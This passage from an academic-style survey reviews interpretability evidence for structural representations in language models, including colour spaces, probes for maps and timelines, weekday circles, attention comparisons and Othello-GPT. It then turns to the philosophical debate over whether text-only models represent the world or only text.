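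They then recorded the activations of three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, for simple sentences such as "the skirt is red". Each colour term appeared in the same set of sentences, so differences in context could not produce the result. They compared the similarities among the activations with those among the colours.

Their score, Kendall's τ, is the share of comparisons with the same order in both tables minus the share with the opposite order. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on these sentences, so about 62% of the comparisons agreed. A score this high was unlikely to arise by chance, and shuffling the colours removed the effect. But fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23. BERT's lead was also small when a probe predicted each colour's position from the activations (0.76 against 0.72, after subtracting the probe's score on shuffled colours).

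The agreement was coarse. In both spaces, violet was close to purple, lavender and pink, and far from olive and black, but the order within such groups did not match consistently. *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023) extended the comparison to more abstract and subjective descriptions of colour, where the match was considerably weaker.

These comparisons can't show that a model uses the similarities. Each test sentence contains one colour word, so the activations for "red" and "pink" come from separate runs of the model. Researchers calculate the distance between them afterwards, so it can't affect either run. The distance could matter in a sentence that mentions both colours, if some later step compares their activations.

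*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler relation, whether two names refer to the same thing. "Georgia" can mean a country or a US state, while "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" are the same team. In Llama-2 7B, the activations for the two Georgias overlap at the start of the network and are clearly separate by layer 8. On a scale where 1 is perfect, five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 when one name referred to several things, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when several names referred to one thing.

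Sakata and colleagues interpret this as an isomorphism between the models' representations and the structure of knowledge about real entities. The only relation that matches is *is the same thing as*, so this structure is much simpler than a colour space or a map. Before scoring the activations, they compressed them to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the correct labels to find the dimensions that best separate the entities. Like a probe, this can make a structure look more prominent than it is, although fastText vectors did worse after the same treatment. The models predicted words better when the entities were better separated, which suggests that the separation is useful, but this is a correlation.

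### Places and dates

In a much larger study, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for maps and timelines. They collected the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and tens of thousands more in the United States and New York City. They also collected historical figures with the years of their deaths, songs, films and books with their release dates, and dated newspaper headlines. They ran each name through language models, recorded the activations at its last token, and trained linear probes to predict the location or date.

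Gurnee and Tegmark used Llama-2 and Pythia, which other researchers had already trained, and trained only the probes. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* wrongly describes them as training the language models on a special dataset of places and events. The error matters because a map would be less surprising in a model trained to produce one.

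The probes did well, and better on larger models. A more flexible nonlinear probe improved the results very little. But a good score does not establish that the model has a map. If the model only had a separate direction for each country, a probe could still score well by learning from its training data where the countries are, as in the earlier example of a layer with one unit for each town.

Gurnee and Tegmark therefore also trained probes on data that left out a whole block, such as one country or one century, and tested them on that block. They measured the error for each item as the share of other items that the probe placed closer to the item's true location or date than the item itself. The error is 0 if there are no such items and about 0.5 for random guesses. The table gives the results for the largest Llama-2 model. The first column of numbers is the share of the variation in location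 or date that an ordinary probe predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Variation predicted | Error with nothing missing | Error on a missing block |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 (country) |
| United States | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 (state) |
| New York City | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 (borough) |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.12 (century) |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.12 (decade) |
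| Headlines | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.20 (year) |

The probes placed countries left out of their training data in roughly the right direction from the rest of the world, but not in the right position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model arranges places in its own coordinates, which the probe has to learn to convert into latitude and longitude. They could not rule out a hierarchy of regions that cuts across national borders. For New York, the error on a left-out borough was close to chance. Leaving out centuries or decades made hardly any difference, so the evidence for a timeline is better than the evidence for a map.

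To find out whether the model uses this information, they looked for single units whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. One unit in Llama-2 7B tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They tested it with sentences that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". Fixing the unit at different values could change the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

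They also switched off single units that tracked location and listed the predictions that worsened most. Switching off one unit made the model worse at completing the climate codes that encyclopedias give for towns, and switching off another made it worse at predicting "Europe" after a description of one of the oldest cities there. These are the kinds of mistake one would expect if the units carry geographical information, though the lists contain only the ten worst cases for each unit.

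In the experiment with dates, changing the value of a single unit led to a corresponding change in the date the model gave. In Shea's terms, the unit's values therefore seem to be organised, like the dances of honeybees. But to date a song, the model needs only the value for that song and does not have to compare it with the value for another.

### Moving cities on the map

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) tried to fill this gap for places, using two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They say that distances between activations correlate highly with distances on the ground, but the average τ for countries was only about 0.21. Their main contribution was to change the activations.

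The researchers gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of" and changed the activation for the city's name halfway through the network. In one version of the test, they adjusted the activation in 80 small steps so that a probe would read the city's true coordinates from it more accurately. In the other, they adjusted it to make the probe's reading less accurate.

Pushing the activations towards the true coordinates raised the model's accuracy by 0.0018, or about one extra correct answer in 550. Pushing them away reduced accuracy almost to zero. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model uses its representation of space, and suggested that the improvement was tiny because the model was already close to the best it could do.

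Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that a push towards the true coordinates stops once the probe's reading is correct, but a push away can continue indefinitely. After 80 steps, the activation may be unlike anything the model normally produces, and later layers might then fail regardless of what the activation had represented. Ruling this out would require pushing the activation equally far in a random direction. Chen and colleagues report that random changes had no effect in a related experiment with a classifier, but they do not report this control for the model's own predictions.

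Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to name a city's country from the last layer of GPT-Neo, then pushed the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose, and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change its answer. General damage to the activation would not produce this pattern. But because they built the classifier themselves, the result is better evidence of what information reaches the last layer than of what the model does with it.

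Naming a city's country is also a poor test of whether the model uses distances. Someone could know that Lyon is in France and Turin is in Italy without knowing that the two cities are close together. On Shea's account, a correspondence with distances would explain success at this task only if the model worked out the country from the distances.

### From a country to its capital

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that subtracting the vector for "France" from the vector for "Paris" and adding the vector for "Italy" gives a vector close to the one for "Rome". The difference between the vectors for a country and its capital is therefore roughly the same for different countries. Researchers did this arithmetic on the word vectors after training, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*,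 found that language models sometimes do it themselves.

The vector at each layer can be translated into the word that the model would predict if it stopped there. When GPT-2 Medium had to name the capital of Poland, its middle layers gave "Poland". At layer 19, the prediction suddenly changed to "Warsaw" because that layer's feedforward network added a vector.

Merullo and colleagues copied this vector and added it while the model processed a different text, which repeated three unrelated words and the name of a country. Nothing in this text suggested that a capital was relevant, and the model normally continued the pattern by predicting "China". Adding the vector changed the prediction to "Beijing". They also found vectors with similar effects for capitalising a word and putting a verb into the past tense.

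The method often failed. Across all countries, the correct capital rose on average from about tenth place to third in the model's ranking of possible next words, but it came first only 21.3% of the time. The correct answer came first 53.5% of the time for capitalising and 7.8% for the past tense. For about 37% of countries, the added vector had no real effect, perhaps because the model had rarely seen the country and its capital together. Occasionally, adding the vector produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues found the mechanism only for one-to-one relations, where each item has a single partner. The model did not seem to need the mechanism when the answer already appeared in the text.

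This case comes closer to Shea's condition than the maps do. Let V be the relation between two vectors that differ by the added vector, and let H be the relation between a country and its capital. The model uses V to get from the vector for Poland to the vector for Warsaw, much as the firing of one place cell may set off the firing of the next. If the vectors for Armenia and its capital do not differ by the added vector, the model gives the wrong answer, so a mismatch between V and H would explain the mistake.

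But the researchers varied the added vector, not the arrangement of countries and capitals. To show that success depends on the arrangement, they would have to move one country's vector slightly and predict which wrong city the model would name. An added vector might instead work as an instruction to name the capital, which later parts of the network carry out in some other way. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) can be read this way. It describes a vector that makes another model, GPT-J, mention capitals in ordinary prose. Asked to continue a sentence about the city one has to visit in Italy, GPT-J normally wrote about Florence, but with the vector added it wrote about Rome.

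### The circle of weekdays

Weekdays and months repeat, so a circle suits them better than a line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few vectors from a long learned list. They grouped the learned vectors that pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations each group could reproduce. In one group, the activations for the seven days formed a ring in calendar order, and in another, the activations for the twelve months did the same.

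A ring needs two dimensions, but any two unrelated features also take up two dimensions. Engels and colleagues therefore counted a feature as genuinely two-dimensional only if no rotation would split it into two parts that vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, would fail this test if they varied independently. On a ring, the two coordinates constrain each other. When one is at its maximum, for instance, the other must be zero.

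A circle is useful for calculating with days. If we number the days from Monday, finding the day five days after Thursday means adding 5 to 4 and subtracting 7 to get 2, which is Tuesday. On a circle, we can move five steps from Thursday without subtracting anything. Engels and colleagues gave problems of this kind to Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They changed the activations within the circle and concluded that the models use these circles to solve the problems. They also reported that phrases about an early or late time of day moved a day's activation slightly towards the previous or next day, respectively, as if the circle represented time continuously.

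Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, revise this last claim. They agree that the days of the week form a circle. But researchers observe only seven points and draw the circle through them, and the places between the points may have no meaning in the model. They tested this possibility mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

In one experiment, researchers moved the activation for a day around the ring in equal steps, near the start of the network, and measured how much the output changed. It changed very little near each of the seven days and rapidly between them. The same happened when they moved the activation inwards or outwards from a day. The model seems to have seven stable regions, one around each day. Some of this pattern came from changes in how likely the model was to name a weekday next, but a weaker version remained when they excluded those words. Other researchers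 had found smoother changes, but they had moved the activations near the end of the network, where a change passes through fewer layers before reaching the output.

In another experiment, the model read sentences that gave a clock time and a day. Neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart on the ring, so if the ring represented time continuously, half a day would correspond to about 26 degrees. The clock time moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees. Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", moved them by similar amounts. 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring.

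Gupta and colleagues then gave the model sentences to complete with an hour, such as one about a train that leaves on Wednesday "at around". Moving the activation along the ring towards Thursday had almost no effect on the predicted hour. Moving it equally far along a direction outside the ring that separated late times from early ones changed the prediction by one or two hours. This is a much better control than Chen and colleagues had, because the two moves were the same size and only one had much effect on the answer.

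Sentences expressing uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between the spokes either, nor did tens of thousands of excerpts from web pages. Changing the context shifted all seven days together without turning the ring. The vehicles are therefore probably seven clusters of activation patterns, as Shea proposed for simpler networks, rather than every point on a circle. The clusters can still be in the same order as the days of the week.

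The model may not use this order to calculate its answers. If it turns the vector for Thursday five steps around the ring to reach Tuesday, it uses relations among the days, and errors in their spacing would cause errors in its answers. But a model could instead memorise all 49 combinations of a day and a number from one to seven. Changing a day's position on the ring would alter the answer in either case, so the interventions by Engels and colleagues are good evidence that the days' positions matter in their tasks, but weaker evidence that the distances between them do. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which found that a model can arrange a repeating concept in a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

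### What attention can compare

Mallory argues that language models have a part that is well suited to using relations among vehicles. This part is the attention head, which decides how much information to bring in from each of the other tokens by comparing vectors. It works in four steps:

1. Multiply the current token's vector x by a table of weights, Q. The result is called the query.
2. Multiply each available token's vector y by another table, K. The results are called keys.
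3. Calculate a score for each of these tokens: score = (Qx · Ky) / √d, where the dot stands for the inner product and d is the number of entries in the query.
4. Turn the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and bring over information from each token in proportion to its share.

For example, if three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small difference in score can therefore greatly change what the head brings over.

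The score depends on two vectors at once, so a head can respond to a relation between them. Mallory argues that this is what makes attention powerful, because content that was only implicit in the relations between activations becomes available for further processing. He contrasts attention with a recurrent network, which processes a text one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a single vector. In his view, such a network has no operation that computes relations between the vectors for different tokens, so it lacks structural representations of this kind.

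Attention scores depend on inner products, so Mallory's description of attention as comparing distances is not quite right. If Q and K leave vectors unchanged, the inner product of (1, 1) with itself is 2, but its inner product with the more distant vector (10, 10) is 20. Scores follow distances only under special conditions, such as when all the vectors have the same length. A head can also give one token a high score whatever the query is, in which case the relation between the two vectors makes no difference.

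A more serious difficulty comes from the weights in Q and K. In the layer with one unit for each of the four towns, every pair of different towns is equally far apart. With a separate weight for every pair, training could set the scores to any numbers, such as 1 for A and B and 6 for A and D. The head would then treat the pairs differently, although nothing in the arrangement of the vectors corresponds to the road. This is the kind of arbitrary relation that Shea's conditions exclude. One way to tell whether the scores come from an arrangement that matches the road or from memorised pairs is to give the head a town it has never compared with the others. The new scores should be about right only if they come from such an arrangement.

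The claim about recurrent networks is also too strong. At each step, a simple recurrent network calculates

new state = g(W × old state + U × new input),

where W and U are tables of weights and g is a function that bends or clips the result. Suppose that the state holds the value 3 for town B when the network reads the value 8 for town D. One unit can subtract 8 from 3 and replace the negative result with zero. Another can subtract 3 from 8 and get 5. The sum of the two units is 5, the size of the gap, and it would be 5 if the towns came in the opposite order. A recurrent network can therefore be sensitive to a relation between two vehicles, as long as it still holds the earlier one when the later one arrives.

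The remaining difference is one of convenience, though a large one. A recurrent network has to learn which comparisons it will need and keep the relevant values in a state of fixed size. An attention head keeps the earlier vectors separate and can score every pair, which means 499,500 pairs of different tokens in a text of 1,000 tokens. Mallory is right that this makes relations easier to use, but it doesn't follow that any particular relation in a model, such as the similarity of red and pink, contributes to the model's success.

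In one case studied by researchers at Anthropic, attention does seem to use a relation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines are all about the same width. To determine whether the next word fits, the model needs both the length of the current line and the usual line length in the text. It represents both on curved surfaces in activation space, where similar lengths lie close together. Attention heads align the two surfaces and compare the vectors. When the researchers changed the part of an activation that carried the current line's length, where the model broke the line also changed.

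If the current line has 52 characters and lines are usually 60 characters long, eight characters are left, which is enough for a space and a five-letter word. The same is true if the current line has 72 characters and the usual length is 80. Neither length alone determines whether the word fits, so the model has to respond to the relation between them. The relation between the model's representations of the two lengths also stands for a relation between the lengths themselves. Shea's definition of structural representation requires this, and the example of the eyes did not meet the requirement. The evidence concerns one narrow skill in one model, and the lengths are features of text rather than of the world outside it.

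### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board, and a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. They gave it neither a board nor the rules. After training, it nearly always predicted legal moves, and a probe could read the state of each square from its activations.

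The researchers then changed the activations until the probe decoded a different board. The model's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed in 2023 that a linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) have since tried to define what such results should establish. Roughly, a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a weighted sum, can compute a simplified state of the world from the network's activations. The network uses the world model if that state is enough to determine its output. It has learned the world model only if no equally simple function can compute the state from the network's input. The last condition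 matters for the maps and capitals, because a weighted sum can already recover rough versions of both from counts of which words occur together. Othello seems more likely to meet this condition, because a single move can flip discs several squares away, so a weighted sum of the moves should predict the board poorly.

The definition gives a reason to test whether the model's representation of the board is coherent. Different openings can lead to the same position, and a model whose output depends only on the position should allow the same continuations after each. Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2024. A model trained on artificially generated games did well, but one trained on championship games often treated two openings differently even though they led to the same board. Earlier tests had not revealed this problem.

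Li and colleagues doubt that tests of behaviour can establish that a model has a world model, since a program could play noughts and crosses perfectly from a table of moves. They are right about success, but failure is still informative, because if a model predicts different moves for the same position, something other than its record of the position must be affecting the output.

Othello-GPT's board is a strong example of inner states that affect behaviour, but it is not clearly a structural representation. The legality of a move depends on how squares are related, so the model has to combine information about several of them. But the probes and interventions concern the contents of individual squares, and they do not show that the directions for neighbouring squares are related in a way that matches the layout of the board. The model may store information about rows and diagonals in its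 weights, separately from the contents of the squares.

### From single states to relations

The table sorts the cases by what the experiments support.

| Case | Correspondence shown? | Effect of single states shown? | Sensitivity to a relation shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour words | Yes, but it is weak | No | No |
| Names for the same thing | Yes, for *same* and *different* | No | No |
| Places | Yes, less clearly for distances | Partly | No |
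| Dates | Yes | Yes | No |
| Countries and capitals | Yes, roughly | Yes, with many failures | Partly |
| Weekdays | Yes, for seven separate days | Yes | Not settled |
| Othello board | Yes, for the contents of the squares | Yes | No |
| Length of a line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers could test the last condition for places with existing methods. They could ask a model which of two cities is further north and shift the activations for both cities the same distance along the direction that corresponds to latitude. If the model compares the two positions, its answer should stay the same. The answer should switch if they shift only the southern city's activations far enough north to pass the other city's, but not if they shift them the same distance in an unrelated direction.

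A further check, for success relevance, would compare the model's answers with the order in which a probe places pairs of cities. Rome is slightly further north than New York. If the probe also places Rome further north, the model should answer correctly when asked which city is further north. For pairs that the probe puts in the wrong order, the model should tend to answer wrongly, and moving the two activations into the right order should correct the answer. If the model answers just as well for pairs that its inner map gets wrong, it must be finding the answer in some other way.

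## Does a model trained on text represent the world or only the text?

Many language models are trained only on text and have only text as input and output, so they have encountered writing about cities and colours but never a city or a colour. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker uses it to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

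Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, on separate desert islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply that way to similar messages. But it could not build the catapult, or pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks, A asks for help and the octopus has nothing useful to send.

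Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Later models give sensible advice about bears, so the octopus thought experiment is no longer a good guide to how models trained only on text perform. But the argument about meaning does not depend on bad performance, because even a helpful reply would come from patterns among words, and it is hard to see what would connect those patterns to bears.

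### Laying the words over the things

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard replied that a matching structure could connect words to things. People use language to talk about the world, so words for similar things tend to occur in similar contexts. A model that learns these contexts will arrange its vectors for words roughly as the things are arranged. If the arrangement is irregular enough, only one way of matching the vectors to things fits well, and a learner could find it without being shown what any word refers to.

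Søgaard imagines a radio with a pattern-finding program and a one-pixel camera. From talk shows, the program learns that people use "violet" and "purple" in very similar contexts, and "yellow" and "turquoise" in somewhat different ones. If its arrangement of colour words matches the camera's arrangement of colours, the program can work out which word goes with which colour. Søgaard makes an exception for words that lie at equal distances on a sphere. The exception should be wider, because any symmetrical arrangement can be matched in more than one way, like the four towns at the corners of a square.

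He also compared BERT, a language model, with a network that recognises images. He used known pairs, such as a picture of an apple and the word "apple", to fit a linear mapping from the image network's vectors to BERT's. When he applied the mapping to new images, the right word was among the 100 nearest of 79,059 candidates in 68% of cases, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance.

The two arrangements are clearly similar, but the mapping between them relied on known pairs, and the octopus has none. Vec2vec needed no pairs, but it connected text with text. In each of these cases, someone or something also has access to both arrangements. The radio has a camera, and Søgaard had both networks. The octopus has only its own arrangement, which may closely match the things on the islands even if the octopus never uses the match. So Søgaard gives good reason to think that a model trained only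 on text would need little help to connect its words with things, but less reason to think that it has already done so.

Søgaard points out that the octopus could notice when messages arrive, and so connect "winter" or "storm" with a time of year. A few such links could determine what the rest of its arrangement stands for, provided the octopus had some use for that arrangement.

### A match with text or a match with the world?

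Søgaard's reply assumes that patterns in text match patterns in the world. If they do, a model that matches the text will also match the world, even if it never uses that second match. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams says the main rival to the claim that language models represent the world is that they use only their match with the text. For example, a model might succeed because its activations match how people use words such as "turquoise" and "navy", while their match with the colours is a side effect. On this account, the model's inner structures capture statistical relations among some groups of words, but the model need not memorise all its training text.

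We need cases in which the structure of the world differs from the structure of the text to find out whether the model's match to the world or its match to the text matters, as with distance and brightness in Shea's example of the rat.

Patterns in text sometimes differ from patterns in the world. Bender and Koller mention four-legged dogs. Almost all dogs have four legs, but people rarely write "four-legged dog", presumably because there is no need to. Williams suggests that "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". In such cases, whether a model succeeds because it matches the text or because it matches the world depends on what counts as success.

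### Poland moves its capital

Williams uses a hypothetical case to separate two descriptions of what a model trained on text is doing. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but at first hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the model. When a user asks for the capital of Poland, the model still answers "Warsaw".

| Task | Is "Warsaw" a success before the move? | After the move, before people hear of it? | After most people have heard? |
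|---|---|---|---|
| Give the most probable next word | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name the capital | Yes | No | No |

The model behaves the same way under both descriptions, so we can't tell from its present behaviour which one is right. Williams follows Shea in looking at the behaviour's history, because a task function depends on what stabilised the behaviour. A frog, for example, snaps at any small black thing that flies by because these things have usually been flies, and flies fed it. It therefore fails if it catches something inedible. For a language model, the stabilising process is training.

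Most models begin with pretraining. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token in an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. If the text repeats a popular falsehood, the adjustment makes the model more likely to predict that falsehood.

Many models are then trained on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, often under instructions to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which scores new answers in place of people, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to get higher scores. In these comparisons, people can reject an answer because it is false. Williams concludes that a model trained only by pretraining has the task of producing probable text, whereas human feedback can give a model the task of producing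 true answers.

### Do raters reward truth?

A rater who has not heard about Kraków will prefer "Warsaw". The reward model adds a further delay, because it will keep scoring "Warsaw" higher until someone retrains it. So it might be more accurate to say that feedback stabilises answers that seem true to raters.

Truth arguably still explains the ratings, since raters believed that Warsaw was the capital because it was. But in the same way, truth helps to explain why a pretrained model gets credit for predicting "Warsaw", since people write that Warsaw is the capital because it is.

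A better defence of the distinction relies on cases where truth and common usage differ. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will reject an answer that names Sydney, however natural it sounds. Pretraining contains no such check on the model's own answers. Feedback therefore favours a true answer, even when a false one sounds more natural, if raters know the facts or look them up, but it rewards any misconception they all share. If a model's training history determines its task, that task may be to answer truly on some subjects and only plausibly on others.

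The two kinds of training are also less distinct than the argument suggests. Millière and Buckner (2026) write in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers typically train a pretrained model on curated examples of questions and answers before they use human rankings. At this stage the model learns from existing text that people have selected. Similarly, an encyclopedia's editors have removed many errors before a model learns from it. In both cases, truth affects which words the model gets credit for, although nobody judges the model's own answers. A theory based on what stabilised a behaviour seems to have to give this influence some weight. The difference between predicting text and giving true answers would then be a matter of degree.

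### Using the world to predict the text

Even if a model's only task is to predict text, it might do so using internal structure that matches the world's. Natural selection favoured rats that left more offspring, but a rat's brain may still represent distances, because this helps the rat find food and so reproduce. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because a model was trained to predict tokens, it can do nothing else. This inference leaves out later training and treats the goal of training as a full description of what the trained system does.

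Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer towards the mistakes such a person would make. This could be efficient because the facts help explain what geographers, careless students and satirists all write about Australia, even though they write different things. A model with one record of the facts and a way to adjust for each kind of writer might predict them all better than one that stored the average of what they write.

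The best evidence that a model trained to predict text can learn to do so by tracking what the text describes is Othello-GPT, whose internal record of the board affects the moves it predicts. But the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal in each position, so the position is an excellent guide to the next move. In ordinary text, the next word depends on the topic, the style and the writer's mistakes as well as on the situation described. Millière and Buckner hold that Othello-GPT exploits a structural correspondence, but they consider it more controversial to claim that ordinary language models exploit correspondences with the real world.

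Shea's rule against relations that matter only through a correlation with something else supports the view that these models represent only text. For a pretrained model, the location of Poland's capital seems to matter only because it affects what people write. When the facts and the writing differ, as in the case of Kraków, the model has to follow the writing to predict successfully. This is a good reason to say that a simple record of country and capital in such a model represents what people write. The argument is less convincing for a model that uses one record of the facts to predict what many kinds of writers will write, because no single pattern in their writing matches that record. So to decide what a particular model represents, we need to know how it makes its predictions.

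### Tightening one match at a time

Williams proposes an experiment to find out. It has four steps:

1. Choose a subject on which the facts differ from the patterns in text, such as countries whose capital is not the city people mention most.
2. Change the model's activations so that their arrangement matches the facts more closely.
3. Separately, change them so that their arrangement matches the patterns in text more closely.
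4. Compare how much each change improves the model's performance.

If a model's internal structure matches both the text and the world, the match that improves performance more is probably the one the model uses. Weakening that match should reduce performance more than weakening the other. Performance means how probable the model's answers are as continuations of the text if the model has only been pretrained, and how often they are true if it has also been trained with human feedback. These two measures could in principle favour different matches.

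Suppose people mention London together with New York more often than with Brussels, although Brussels is much closer. A researcher could move the model's activation for Brussels towards its activation for London to match the map, or move the one for New York towards London's to match the pattern of mentions. If the model uses distances between activations to answer which of the two cities is nearer to London, the first change should improve its answers and the second should make them worse. If it uses them to continue a list of financial centres that begins with London, the effects might be reversed. A model could use one match for some sentences and the other for the rest, so the experiment would have to cover many kinds of question.

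The example also shows that the experiment can't rule out every explanation based on text alone. When people write about which city is nearer to London, they almost always name Brussels. Someone who thinks the model only matches text could therefore appeal to what people write about distances instead of the simpler pattern of mentions, and what people write about distances matches the map almost perfectly. A model trained only on text learns everything it knows about the world from text, so some textual pattern will always fit as well as the facts do.

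The experiment can still rule out simple patterns in text, and it makes explanations that rely on complicated ones harder to defend. If a model gives the right answer for two villages that nobody has compared in writing, it is not relying on a record of what people wrote about that pair. Someone who thinks the model represents only text would have to say that it matches what people would write if they compared the villages correctly, which is hard to distinguish from saying that it matches where the villages are.

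In a study Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment by moving the activations for cities and checking whether the model still named the right country. Williams would have scored the answers for probability rather than truth, because the models had learned only to predict text. He also points out that the researchers changed only the match with the map, so the results don't show whether changing a match with the text would have had a larger effect.

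The first reservation probably makes little difference here, because for almost every city the true country is also the most probable answer. The second is more serious. Cities in the same country are often close together, and people probably also mention them together, so pushing a city away from its true coordinates may have damaged both matches. The abstract of the version published in *Mind & Language* accordingly calls it a live possibility that text-bound models represent the world, but researchers can establish this only by eliminating "more deflationary" accounts of what the models represent.

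### Information that passes through people

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, defend a more optimistic answer that relies mainly on information rather than structure. Their title refers to a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990, which is how the symbols a computer program manipulates could connect with the world. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a dictionary written entirely in Chinese can look up each symbol but will find only more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask Harnad's question about the vectors in a language model.

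Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five things that people call grounding. A representation can be linked to the senses and movement, to other words, to the shared understanding between speakers, to a body of knowledge, or to the thing it represents. They argue that the central problem concerns the last of these, referential grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that this is the relevant kind but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

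*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière, appeared in its final journal version in 2026. In a blog post of the same name, they restate their two conditions for an inner state to represent something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and a process such as evolution or training must have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system. They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. For example, coconuts affect people, people write about coconuts, and the writing affects the model. We learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly too, from what other people tell us. Models can meet the second condition when developers train them to give accurate answers, because states that carry the right information then help them succeed. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that predicting text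 may be enough in a narrow domain such as a board game.

Williams doubts that the indirect link is good enough. People often write about things that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This is a problem if the state has to indicate that a coconut is present. But writing can also carry information about coconuts in general, such as that they grow on palm trees, and the writer doesn't need a coconut at hand to convey this.

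An inner state that carries information about coconuts also carries information about the word "coconut" and about what writers believe. The first condition does not determine which of these the state represents, so the second must. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account therefore depends on training history as much as Williams's does, and it faces the same question about raters who reward what seems true. They do not claim that a model with grounded states understands language or has a mind, and they allow that its states may represent features of the world that match no human concept.

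What the model's words refer to is a separate question. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke. People can refer to someone they know almost nothing about if they got the name through a chain of speakers that leads back to that person. A model's words might refer in the same way, through the people who wrote its training text. If so, the octopus's messages could be about coconuts even if nothing inside the octopus represents a coconut. However, Kripke required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a language model can have such an intention.

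### A class of appropriate texts

Philosophers of science ask what a scientific model represents to its users. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, asks this about language models. In his view, a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, and its makers construct this class. He rejects the views that it represents the structure of natural language or directly represents the world. People mostly use the model to produce fictitious members of the class. Someone who talks to a chatbot is therefore taking part in a fiction, and her own imagination contributes a great deal to it. The fiction can still have real effects when people adopt what the chatbot produces.

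The proposal fits the way models are trained quite well, because developers decide which answers to treat as appropriate. It also conflicts less with Coelho Mollo and Millière than it first appears, since they ask about states inside the model and Ruyant asks about the model as a whole. A novelist who invents letters from nineteenth-century Paris produces fictitious examples of a kind of text, but she may rely on accurate beliefs about Paris to make them convincing. Similarly, a model of appropriate texts could contain states that represent cities. And if developers count only true answers as appropriate, then what is appropriate depends partly on the world, so "Warsaw" would stop being an appropriate answer to a question about Poland's capital if the capital moved.

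### Systems that see, act and learn from results

Many current systems are no longer limited to text, since some also take images, some search the web or run programs, and some control robots. Bender and Koller did not claim that their argument covered every such system. They accepted that a system could learn something about meaning if its training data connected words with things, for example through photographs.

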